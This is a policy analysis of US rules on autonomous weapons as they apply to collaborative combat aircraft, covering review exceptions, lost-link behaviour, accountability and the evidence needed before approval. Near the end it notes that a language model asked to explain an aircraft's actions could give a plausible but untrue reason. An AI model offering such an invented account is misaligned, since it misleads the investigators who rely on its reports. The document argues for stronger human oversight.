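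- An **autonomous** weapon system, once somebody has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon system is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before it enters formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The system needs a second approval before operational use, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as operational use, so the 2026 firings did not need the second approval.

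The officials must verify, among other things, that the system attacks only within the time and area the commander and operator intend, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the system.

Four kinds of system do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging materiel (broadly, equipment and not people)
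- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by engaging materiel
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include jamming a radar

The 2023 version added the exception for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that it made armed robots easier to develop. Under this exception, a CCA that automatically shoots down a missile aimed at itself or another CCA might need no senior review, as long as an operator can stop it. If the missile is aimed at an F-35, the exception for crewed platforms could apply.

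An enemy fighter is a harder case because it has a pilot inside. A lawyer could argue that the target is the aircraft and not the pilot, but that argument would at least need testing before an air force relied on it to avoid a review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if one of the reviewing officials requests a waiver because of an urgent military need. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The provision also adds legal reviews to an earlier law on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

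The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan, so part of the review depends on work that is unfinished. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that in February the office responsible had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The reviewers can still reject a dangerous weapon, but they have less guidance on how to judge its software.

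### Three ways to choose the target

The directive would probably classify three versions of the radar attack as follows.

| What the pilot and the CCA do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot picks the vehicle, and the CCA attacks it | Semi-autonomous | Not needed if the CCA has no autonomous mode |
| The CCA proposes the vehicle, and the pilot approves it | Semi-autonomous, if the pilot really controls the choice | Not needed if the CCA has no autonomous mode |
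| The pilot approves an area, and the CCA attacks any matching radar it finds there | Autonomous | Needed, unless an exception applies |

The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track targets, guide itself to them and choose when to fire. If the pilot picks the target vehicle, the CCA could wait for a better angle before firing and still count as semi-autonomous.

If the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) proposes the vehicle as a target, the classification depends on whether the operator keeps control over the decision to select it. Pressing "approve" formally meets this condition, but the pilot has less control over the decision if they see only a symbol labelled "radar" and have four seconds to respond.

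A small software change could also put a CCA in a different category. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, one version of the software attacked unless the participant vetoed the attack within 30 seconds. A CCA built this way would be an autonomous weapon under operator supervision, because it could attack without further input. If the pilot was distracted and didn't respond, it would fire, whereas a CCA that needs consent would not.

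When the pilot approves an area, the order's description of the target determines whether the pilot or the software selects the targets. The directive counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank or aircraft. A pilot who orders four CCA to attack the four fighters approaching from the north has selected the targets, even if the CCA decide among themselves which one shoots at which fighter. But if the order is to attack any fighter of a given model inside a defined area, the software selects the targets.

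The line is fairly clear when the pilot gives the order but can blur within minutes. If the four fighters split up and two others join them, the CCA has to keep track of which ones the pilot meant. An approval should therefore lapse for any aircraft the CCA loses sight of, because finding it again would be a new identification.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a wider lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means and argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them. For CCA, the most useful update would be a test for when approving a machine's suggestion counts as selecting a target.

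An autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review needs a new review if a change to its algorithms takes it outside the original approval. The Air Force wants to switch a CCA's mission autonomy in hours. It could do this freely with software that only chooses routes, but software that selects targets may need another review.

### What happens to the attack when communications fail

The 2012 version of the directive explicitly stated that if an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons lost communications, the system must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no separate clause on this.

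A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if it loses contact with the operator. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that would then choose its own targets has an autonomous mode, so it loses its exemption from senior review.

A supervised weapon must allow its operator to stop an attack even when something fails, and the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A weapon designed to keep attacking after its operator loses contact with it would be hard to reconcile with that definition of a supervised weapon. Any weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

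But the directive does not require a CCA to abandon every attack as soon as the link drops. If the pilot has selected the radar and the battle manager has given an approval that lasts five minutes, the CCA could lose contact after one minute and still release its weapon. Whether to allow this is a separate decision from whether the CCA stays in the area or flies home. Continuing the attack may be reasonable if the radar stands alone in a field. If friendly troops are moving towards it, the battle manager should allow the CCA to fire only while somebody can still cancel the attack.

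### Whether the directive still applies

In June 2026 the President ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify who must approve an attack.

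Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September and describes the directive as the centre of a debate in Washington over military AI.

The January 2023 text is the latest version that can be confirmed as published. Search's September essay treats the directive as applying to CCA and does not mention a replacement. This is fairly weak evidence that the directive has not changed, because the Pentagon does not always announce such changes. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A unit planning an attack would need to check the current rules with its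 lawyers.

### Britain, China and the Red Cross

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry argued that requiring constant supervision could sometimes be a hindrance, for example when a ship must defend itself against missiles too fast for a person to react to.

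The British and American phrases are about equally permissive. Both could allow a CCA to choose among targets in an approved area if people had set suitable limits. The US directive at least states which officials must examine such a weapon first.

China has proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations describes unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and can develop beyond what people expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, a CCA with a working abort command falls outside it, even if it chooses its own targets. China supports regulating other autonomous weapons.

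The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force without human intervention. Since 2021 it has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others only with limits on the kind of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It would also confine them to situations without civilians, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

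| Position | The CCA proposes, and a person approves | The CCA chooses within an approved area |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review, or without it under an exception |
| British policy (2022) | Allowed if the person's involvement suits the situation | Possibly allowed if people set suitable limits in advance |
| Chinese proposal (2022) | Outside the proposed ban | Outside the ban if a person can stop the attack |
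| ICRC position (2021) | Not an autonomous weapon if the person really selects the target | Only against military objects, within strict limits, and never against people |

The ICRC position would most affect a CCA that chooses its own targets. A search for enemy ships far out at sea might satisfy it, but the radar hunt probably would not, because the vehicle is near a coast where civilians may live and drive.

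### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026. The members did not specify whether the agreement would be binding.

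The convention takes decisions by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. But its resolutions do not bind states, including those most likely to build CCA.

Without a confirmed outcome from the November conference, an air force should assume that only existing law and national policy limit its use of CCA. Even if the conference agreed to negotiate a protocol, states would have to write and ratify one, and it would bind only those that accepted it. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, however they choose their targets.

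### How approval became a formality

In a 2026 letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops, according to his office. The US Army's use of Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 had already shown that having a person in the approval process may not prevent such attacks.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, partly because of how it was flying. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply, probably because of a fault. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had prepared them to recognise threats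 in general but not to spot false alarms.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so a human was "in the loop" by any definition. But almost everything the firing crew knew came from the system that had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. With a minute to act and a missile apparently flying at them, they had little reason or opportunity to question the identification.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Patriot's software had falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first Directive 3000.09, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed to fire. Because the battery was in an automatic firing mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. Nobody had given an order to shoot, and the people in charge thought they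 were only preparing for that decision.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so roughly a third of its warnings would be wrong.

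A CCA could reproduce both failures. If its software identifies the vehicle as a radar, sends the pilot a picture already labeled "radar", and asks for approval, the pilot may check only the label. If the battle manager then approves the attack because the pilot reported "radar confirmed", both approvals rest on the software's identification, which neither person has checked independently.

Several changes would make the approval worth more:

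- The approver should see the evidence for the identification, including what does not fit.
- At least one person should check it against another source, such as a different sensor or a plot of friendly positions.
- The order that arms a weapon should never also be able to release it.
- The display should show whether the CCA will fire if the operator does nothing.

These measures take time and attention, and they will not prevent every mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in autonomous weapons, but he opens with a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan and acknowledges in his title how badly people can get such decisions wrong. A person is useful in the process if they have information the software lacks or time to question its output.

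### The dispute over speed

Some military planners argue that human approval will be too slow to be useful in air combat. Suppose an enemy fighter fires a missile at the CCA from 30 nautical miles away. If the missile averages 2,000 knots and the CCA is flying towards it at 450, they will meet in about 44 seconds. If messages take four seconds in total, the pilot needs 15 seconds to notice and understand the request, and the battle manager needs ten to approve it, only 15 seconds are left for an interceptor to launch and reach the missile. A pilot who is busy with another threat may not answer at all.

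The revised US targeting doctrine describes a move from systems in which people start an action to ones in which AI starts it and people monitor it. According to the text that Bloomberg reviewed, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. NDTV reported that a Pentagon official, asked about the report, said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible only if the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future.

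In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, described by Moscioni, an AI pilot decisively defeated an experienced human pilot in a simulated dogfight. The contest involved only two aircraft, so the AI never had to decide whether the other was an enemy, a friend or an airliner. Its victory is therefore good evidence for letting software manoeuvre an aircraft, but much weaker evidence for letting it select targets.

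The usual reply to the argument about speed is that people can approve attacks before the fight, within limits. The battle manager might tell the lead pilot that the CCA may attack the four fighters north of a certain line for the next three minutes, with no more than four missiles, and must stop if the fighters turn back. The software then decides when to fire, without further approval. Because a person selected the targets, the system would still count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive.

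Early approval works only if the situation stays much the same until the approval expires. At 450 knots, a friendly aircraft flies 22.5 nautical miles in three minutes. An approval that was safe when the battle manager gave it could therefore endanger an aircraft that was 20 miles outside the area at the time. The battle manager can keep other aircraft further away, which restricts them, or shorten the approval. In one minute, a friendly aircraft can cover only 7.5 miles, but the battle manager would have to renew a one-minute approval every minute, because the pilot can give only one order every five minutes.

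Planners may also be tempted to set limits so wide that they restrict little. If a person approves attacks on any enemy aircraft within 200 miles for the next six hours, the software would make nearly every decision that matters. At some point the early approval effectively becomes the autonomous case, and an air force should put it through the senior review.

The argument about speed is strongest for incoming missiles, which leave seconds to respond and have nobody aboard. The directive already has exceptions for defending against them. The argument is weaker for a long-range fight with enemy aircraft, where crews may have minutes of warning and identifying the other aircraft is often the slow part. Letting the software fire without human approval would not make a doubtful identification more reliable.

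The need for speed is a fairly poor reason to let the CCA decide whether to attack the radar on the coast. The vehicle may drive off in ten minutes, but that gives the specialist time to look at it and the battle manager time to approve the attack. If it switches on and fires at the F-35s, the CCA can immediately jam it or draw its missiles away, on orders the pilot gave before the search. The battle manager can take another 30 seconds to decide whether to destroy it.

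## Who answers for the aircraft, and how to judge the oversight adequate

Suppose the battle manager orders the CCA to search a box between 25,000 and 30,000 feet while both F-35s fly at 32,000 feet, then hands control of the CCA to the lead F-35 pilot.

- 10:00:00: The CCA confirms that the lead pilot has custody and carries on with the battle manager's search.
- 10:00:40: The second F-35 starts down to 29,000 feet to see under a layer of cloud. Its pilot announces this by radio, but the lead pilot is dealing with a radar warning.
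- 10:01:10: The CCA turns before the end of its search line. The order allows the turn, but nobody expected it.
- 10:01:30: The CCA hits the second F-35 and kills its pilot.

In another version, the CCA flies as expected and at 10:01:30 fires at a lorry with a family inside. The battle manager selected the lorry before the handover, the approval is still valid, and nobody has set the weapons to lock when custody changes.

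Military law and safety investigators would deal with the collision. The law of armed conflict has little to do with it, because that law regulates attacks, not accidents between friendly aircraft. The strike raises questions under both bodies of law.

### What the law requires of each person

To convict an American officer of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must show that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and deliberately or through neglect failed to perform it. Whether the lead pilot could be convicted over the collision therefore depends heavily on the handover procedure. If the procedure requires the receiver to check the inherited task against the height of nearby aircraft, skipping that check may be neglect. If it doesn't mention the task, a defence lawyer can argue that the battle manager wrote the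 order, had both aircraft on radar and should have kept watching. The battle manager's lawyer would answer that custody had already passed.

A similar dispute arose among American officers after two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller in a radar plane handled aircraft on their way to the no-fly zone, and another handled those inside it. *Friendly Fire* (2000), by Scott Snook, describes how the helicopters entered the zone without switching from the first controller to the second, and how nobody in the radar plane warned the F-15 pilots. The Air Force charged one F-15 pilot with negligent homicide and then dropped the case. Only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the controllers, faced a court-martial, and it acquitted him.

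The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. In the strike, that duty falls mainly on the battle manager, who selected the lorry and approved the attack. The lead pilot must stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but a pilot who had 90 seconds and no reason for doubt is unlikely to have breached that duty. A war-crimes conviction would normally require proof that somebody meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, was reckless. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members and prosecuted none, because its investigators found that nobody had known the building was a hospital.

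The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing and failed to prevent or punish. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and an aircraft can't commit one, so the commander who planned the mission is more likely to answer for their own decisions, such as sending up software with a known fault or assigning a pilot who had not trained with it. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* places the duties of distinguishing targets and avoiding excessive harm on people, not weapons, so an officer cannot transfer them to the CCA.

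The dead pilot's family generally could not sue the US government, because the Supreme Court has barred claims for injuries arising from military service, but they could sue the companies. Under a 1988 decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that only it knew about. This defence may apply more readily to a CCA's wing than to its mission autonomy, because a specification that lets software choose its own route leaves the timing of turns imprecise. The aircraft maker and the software supplier may also be different companies and blame each other.

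A CCA accident has already raised the question of the developer's responsibility. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, reports that General Atomics traced the cause to the way the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. The company's president attributed the fault to a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The error was therefore in the flight autonomy, which operators are supposed to be able to take for granted. General Atomics deserves credit for blaming its own software, but the published explanation comes from the company itself.

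Officials who approve a weapon or accept it into service seldom face criminal charges unless they knowingly sign something false. They answer to their superiors and to Congress. Sometimes no official is clearly responsible. According to *GAO*, The Maritime Executive's news report on the 2026 public version of an audit of the US Navy's uncrewed systems, no specific part of the organisation was responsible for technologies that all the systems needed, and those technologies were underfunded. The Navy has since moved about 200 projects from 25 offices under one executive. The audit did not examine control of CCA, but a control system shared by three services could easily have the same problem.

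The state is the easiest party to identify. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a country at war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must, if the case demands it, pay compensation for violations of the laws of war. Nobody has to find a guilty individual first. This rule gives the family in the lorry a party to claim against, although the state may reply that a reasonable mistake was not a violation. The rule helps the dead pilot's family less, since their own government owned both aircraft, and it does not establish which person should have acted differently.

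### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for each death. He considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine makes mistakes, and they cannot predict every choice of a machine that learns. The commanding officer sent the machine but did not control what it chose to attack. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine itself, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, and compares it to sending child soldiers, who are independent enough to kill but too young to bear full responsibility.

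Sparrow's argument has little force against the strike on the lorry, because a person selected the target. It fits the collision better, since the software chose the fatal turn. But people also set the height limits, sent an F-35 down into the search box and arranged a handover during the search. Sparrow was writing about machines that decide whom to attack, so his argument would apply much more closely to a CCA that picked its own targets inside an approved area.

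Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) replies that armed forces already share responsibility along the chain of command. Officers do not control everything their soldiers do either, yet they answer for the soldiers' orders, training and circumstances. On this view, the squadron commander and the battle manager can each answer for their part in the collision even though neither chose the turn.

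Sparrow anticipated an argument of this kind. He accepts that an officer can fairly take responsibility for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place, because the officer knew that shells sometimes miss. But he thinks this becomes unfair as the weapon makes more of the decisions.

Who is right depends on what the commander could have known. Suppose tests had shown that the software turns early on one search line in 200. A commander who had that figure could have kept the F-35s out of the search box, and it would be fair to blame them for not doing so. Without the figure, the commander could not weigh the risk properly, and some of the responsibility belongs to whoever approved the software without measuring its error rate. The gap Sparrow describes can therefore exist, but an air force can make it much smaller by testing. The public statements so far would not help a commander much.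 In February 2026 Colonel Helfrich told the AFA panel, without giving an error rate, that both mission software products had flown as they did in simulation, although his team was still learning to account for wind.

There will still be some deaths that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Engine failures can also cause such deaths, and few people think this makes engines unethical. Sparrow's supporters can answer that an engine does not choose anything, which is a good reason to be stricter about software that selects targets than about software that selects a route.

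### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if the decision-making process behind it responds to reasons and the person has accepted that process as their own. They derive two conditions for a machine from this theory.

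The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that other people may justly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to steer or watch the system at the time, but a person who presses a button without understanding the system does not satisfy them.

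The tracking condition was not met in the collision. Everybody involved had an overriding reason to keep the CCA away from the F-35s, but the CCA had only a height limit that was safe when the battle manager set it. Once the second F-35 descended, the limit no longer served its purpose, and the software did not account for that. Jensen told the AFA panel that in a group of 150 aircraft, everyone has to trust an autonomous aircraft to stay in its block of airspace and keep safe separation. This CCA stayed in its block but did not keep safe separation, because another aircraft had entered the block.

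Whether the tracing condition is met depends on the lead pilot's training. A lead pilot who had flown with this version of the software and understood the turns it makes might satisfy the condition. If the squadron had installed an update that morning without telling the pilots, the lead pilot would not satisfy it, and investigators would have to look to whoever released the update.

The account explains well why putting a person in the loop can fail to provide control. It is less useful to someone who must approve an aircraft, because it sets no threshold for how much the software must respond to or how well the person must understand it. The tracing condition is also too easy to meet, since it requires only "at least one person". An official in Washington might satisfy it while the lead pilot, who understood very little, took all the blame.

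### The person closest to the accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that the human operator nearest to such a system can absorb the blame for a failure, even after having only limited control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish points out that the automation had also shaped the situation in which they made them.

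The lead F-35 pilot is in the same position. The log would record that the CCA was in that pilot's custody when it killed someone, and a news report could accurately say so. But only 20 seconds passed between the turn and the collision. If messages take four seconds and the CCA needs five to move clear, the pilot had 11 seconds to notice the turn, remember where the second F-35 was and choose an order. A pilot who has just taken over an aircraft may need 20 seconds merely to understand what it is doing.

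Elish's warning also applies to having a single named holder of custody. Naming one person prevents two people from each thinking the other is in charge, but it gives investigators a convenient person to blame. One remedy is to record responsibility for the task separately from custody of the aircraft. After a handover, the log would still list the battle manager as responsible for the search until the lead pilot accepted or replaced that task. If the pilot had done neither by 10:01:30, investigators would start with both the pilot's name and the battle manager's.

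This would not excuse a careless pilot. Someone who accepted the search without looking at its height limits, or ignored the CCA for ten minutes afterwards, would have had a fair chance to prevent the collision. Search makes the related argument in War on the Rocks that guidance for these aircraft should define what operators are responsible for when conditions change, because otherwise they have no reason to trust the software or take responsibility for what it does.

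The company blamed its autopilot for the YFQ-42A crash, so the case did not follow Elish's pattern. But nobody died, and the aircraft was a prototype. A fatal accident in an operational squadron would create far more pressure to blame an individual.

### Evidence to demand before approval

Three facts would settle these arguments: who had custody of the aircraft, what that person knew, and how long they had to act. An assessor needs the same facts before the aircraft enters service and should ask for seven kinds of evidence.

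1. A named person has custody at every moment. The test data should show no period with two holders, and no gap longer than the limit set for handovers.
2. The testers have made handovers fail. They should have tried a receiver who refuses, a holder who doesn't release the aircraft, a lost confirmation, an expired timer, and two people who request control together.
3. They have measured how long operators take to notice and correct an error, including errors planted just after a handover.
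4. They have measured workload at the planned number of aircraft per person, during the busiest minutes of the mission.
5. They have cut or jammed the link at each stage of the mission and then restored it.
6. Operators have passed a test on the software version that they will use.
7. An outsider can work out from the logs who ordered what.

If the handover succeeds in all 60 tests for each of the five kinds of failure, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it goes wrong less than 5 per cent of the time in each case. A 5 per cent failure rate is still poor for something that may happen several times on every flight, but the tests would catch the worst faults.

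Averages can hide the results that matter in the third test. Suppose an operator has 32 seconds to stop a wrong turn before the aircraft leaves its area. Operators take 15 seconds in 18 of 20 trials and 50 seconds in the other two. The average is 18.5 seconds, well under the limit, but the aircraft leaves its area in one trial out of ten. The assessor should ask for every result and compare the slowest with the time available.

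Jensen's remarks to the AFA panel suggest a relaxed attitude to training. When somebody asked whether the tablet needed a guidebook and a training syllabus, his unit replied by asking whether people have a manual for their smartphone. He wants the tablet to be that easy to use, which is a sensible aim because it would reduce mistaken button presses under stress. But a pilot who can work the tablet may still not know how the CCA behaves near a boundary or what it does when the link fails. A syllabus could skip the buttons and cover surprises, refused handovers and inherited tasks.

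Jensen told the panel that the unit's staff were also still working out which kinds of people should serve in the new squadrons and whether the Air Force would have to train a new specialty. A training standard is difficult to write until they decide.

Logs can show events in the wrong order if their clocks disagree. If the CCA grants control to the lead pilot two seconds after the battle manager releases it, but the CCA's clock is five seconds slow, the two records will show the grant three seconds before the release. An investigator might conclude that two people had control at once. All the stations therefore need a common time source. Each also needs its own copy of every message, since the CCA's recorder may be lost at sea or captured.

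A complete list of messages still won't show why the software turned early. At the February panel, Jensen described demonstrations in which software engineers searched through code to find out what had happened, and said this would not work in a pilots' debrief. His unit was working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Pentagon-funded research centre, and he hoped eventually to ask a large language model what the autonomy had done and why. Helfrich added that his office was studying which commands and which parts of the software's internal logic it could extract for debriefing. He regards the debriefing tools as part of the weapon system.

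A conversation with a language model would be convenient for training, but a poor basis for deciding who was at fault, because the model could give a plausible reason for what the aircraft did that was not the real one. Investigators should have the sensor inputs, the orders, the software version and the options the software rejected, so they can rerun the moment and see whether the aircraft makes the same turn. An assessor can test whether the records are adequate before any accident by giving a stranger the records of a test flight, picking ten random moments, and asking who had custody at each, who had set the task and what the aircraft was trying to do.

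### What the CCA trials have shown

The table below applies the seven tests to the public record up to early December 2026. "Shown" means the published detail is enough for an outsider to see what happened. "Claimed" means a company or a service has reported a result without that detail. "Not public" means no result has been published, though a service may well have done the test and kept the results secret.

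| Test | Public evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A named holder at every moment | Boeing named the E-7A operator as the Ghost Bat's custodian for one missile firing; no full-mission record exists in public | Claimed for part of a mission |
| Handovers, including failures | Boeing reported that an E-7A operator took control of two Ghost Bats in flight; no results for refusals or timeouts | Ordinary handover claimed; failures not public |
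| Time to notice and correct an error | Search described stopping one wrong turn but gave no time | Not public |
| Workload at the planned ratio | Jensen called the burden "quite high" | Not public |
| Lost link | Officials have described plans and needs, not trial results | Not public |
| Operator training | Airmen ran daily YFQ-44A flights in April; no published syllabus or pass mark | Basic operation shown; standard not public |
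| Logs that reconstruct events | Airmen handled data after flights; debriefing methods were unfinished in February | Data collection claimed; reconstruction not public |

Several official descriptions sound stronger than they are. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, describes the October flight as a demonstration of "airborne tactical control", which does not specify who had custody. Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, reports that the autonomy in the four-hour YFQ-42A flight was activated through a ground station console and that a human operator sent commands to the aircraft, but does not specify whether one person did both. If two people were involved, an assessor would want to know which of them could have overruled the other.

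The same caution applies to weapons. Air Force Materiel Command's summary of the July firing emphasises that people kept oversight of the release, but it does not demonstrate this, because it omits what the person saw, how long they had and whether they could have cancelled. The command also reported in August that it had completed the first evaluations of prototype portable control stations in simulated austere conditions. Those evaluations covered how easily people could move the equipment and how readily its software could change, not whether an operator would notice a mistake.

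The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* presents the April exercise with ordinary airmen as early experimentation to inform tactics and procedures. Jensen told the AFA panel that his unit would be learning and refining ideas rather than verifying that the system meets its requirements. According to the service's description in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*, the Creech exercise moved CCA from a traditional flight-test environment to a realistic operational one. Realistic conditions improve the evidence, but an assessor still needs somebody to set a pass mark in advance and report the failures.

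### Test-office and audit reports

The obvious bodies to assess the oversight are the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Neither office's latest annual report assesses the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) separately. Both reports cover the MQ-25, the Navy's uncrewed tanker, so neither office excludes uncrewed aircraft on principle. Timing partly explains DOT&E's omission, because its report covers the year to September 2025 and the first American CCA prototype had flown only that August.

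In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director judged testing of other weapons to be adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, test articles that differed from the ones in service, poor simulations and too little data. CCA testing is vulnerable to all of these problems. The aircraft's software may change between the test and the mission, and much of the evidence about trust and workload comes from simulators.

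DOT&E found only four of 11 systems operationally effective and three of 13 operationally suitable. Suitability includes reliability, safety and training. These results show that a weapon can reach operational testing and then fail it, but the group is too small and mixed to predict how a CCA would do.

The report also calls for measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure them. For a CCA, surveys should only supplement trials with planted faults.

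GAO's work is more relevant to the schedule. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that had entered a Pentagon route for rapid development since 2018 began with immature technology. The 2025 edition found that none of seven earlier efforts that began this way was ready for production or fielding when it ended. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

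The Air Force has partly followed that advice by buying the mission software separately from the aircraft. But it awarded the production contracts on 17 June 2026, about four months before it announced that a fighter pilot had directed a CCA in flight. Ordering an aircraft does not mean approving every use of it, and Helfrich argues that the first software is only a starting point that operators will help improve. His approach is reasonable if each improvement leads to new tests, because the evidence for the original approval will apply less and less to the aircraft in service as the software changes.

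An assessor who lacks some of the seven kinds of evidence can approve a narrower use instead of refusing. If nobody has tested failed handovers, one ground crew can keep custody from take-off to landing. If nobody has measured workload with four CCA, each pilot can start with one. Without lost-link trials, the aircraft should stay unarmed and over a test range.

A CCA that can't be handed over or carry a weapon gives an F-35 pilot much less help, so in a war a commander may lift these restrictions early. The commander should then sign a record of which tests are missing and why the risk is acceptable, and the pilots should see it before take-off. After a collision like the one at 10:01:30, investigators would know who had accepted the risk of an untested handover before they asked what the lead pilot did in the last 20 seconds.
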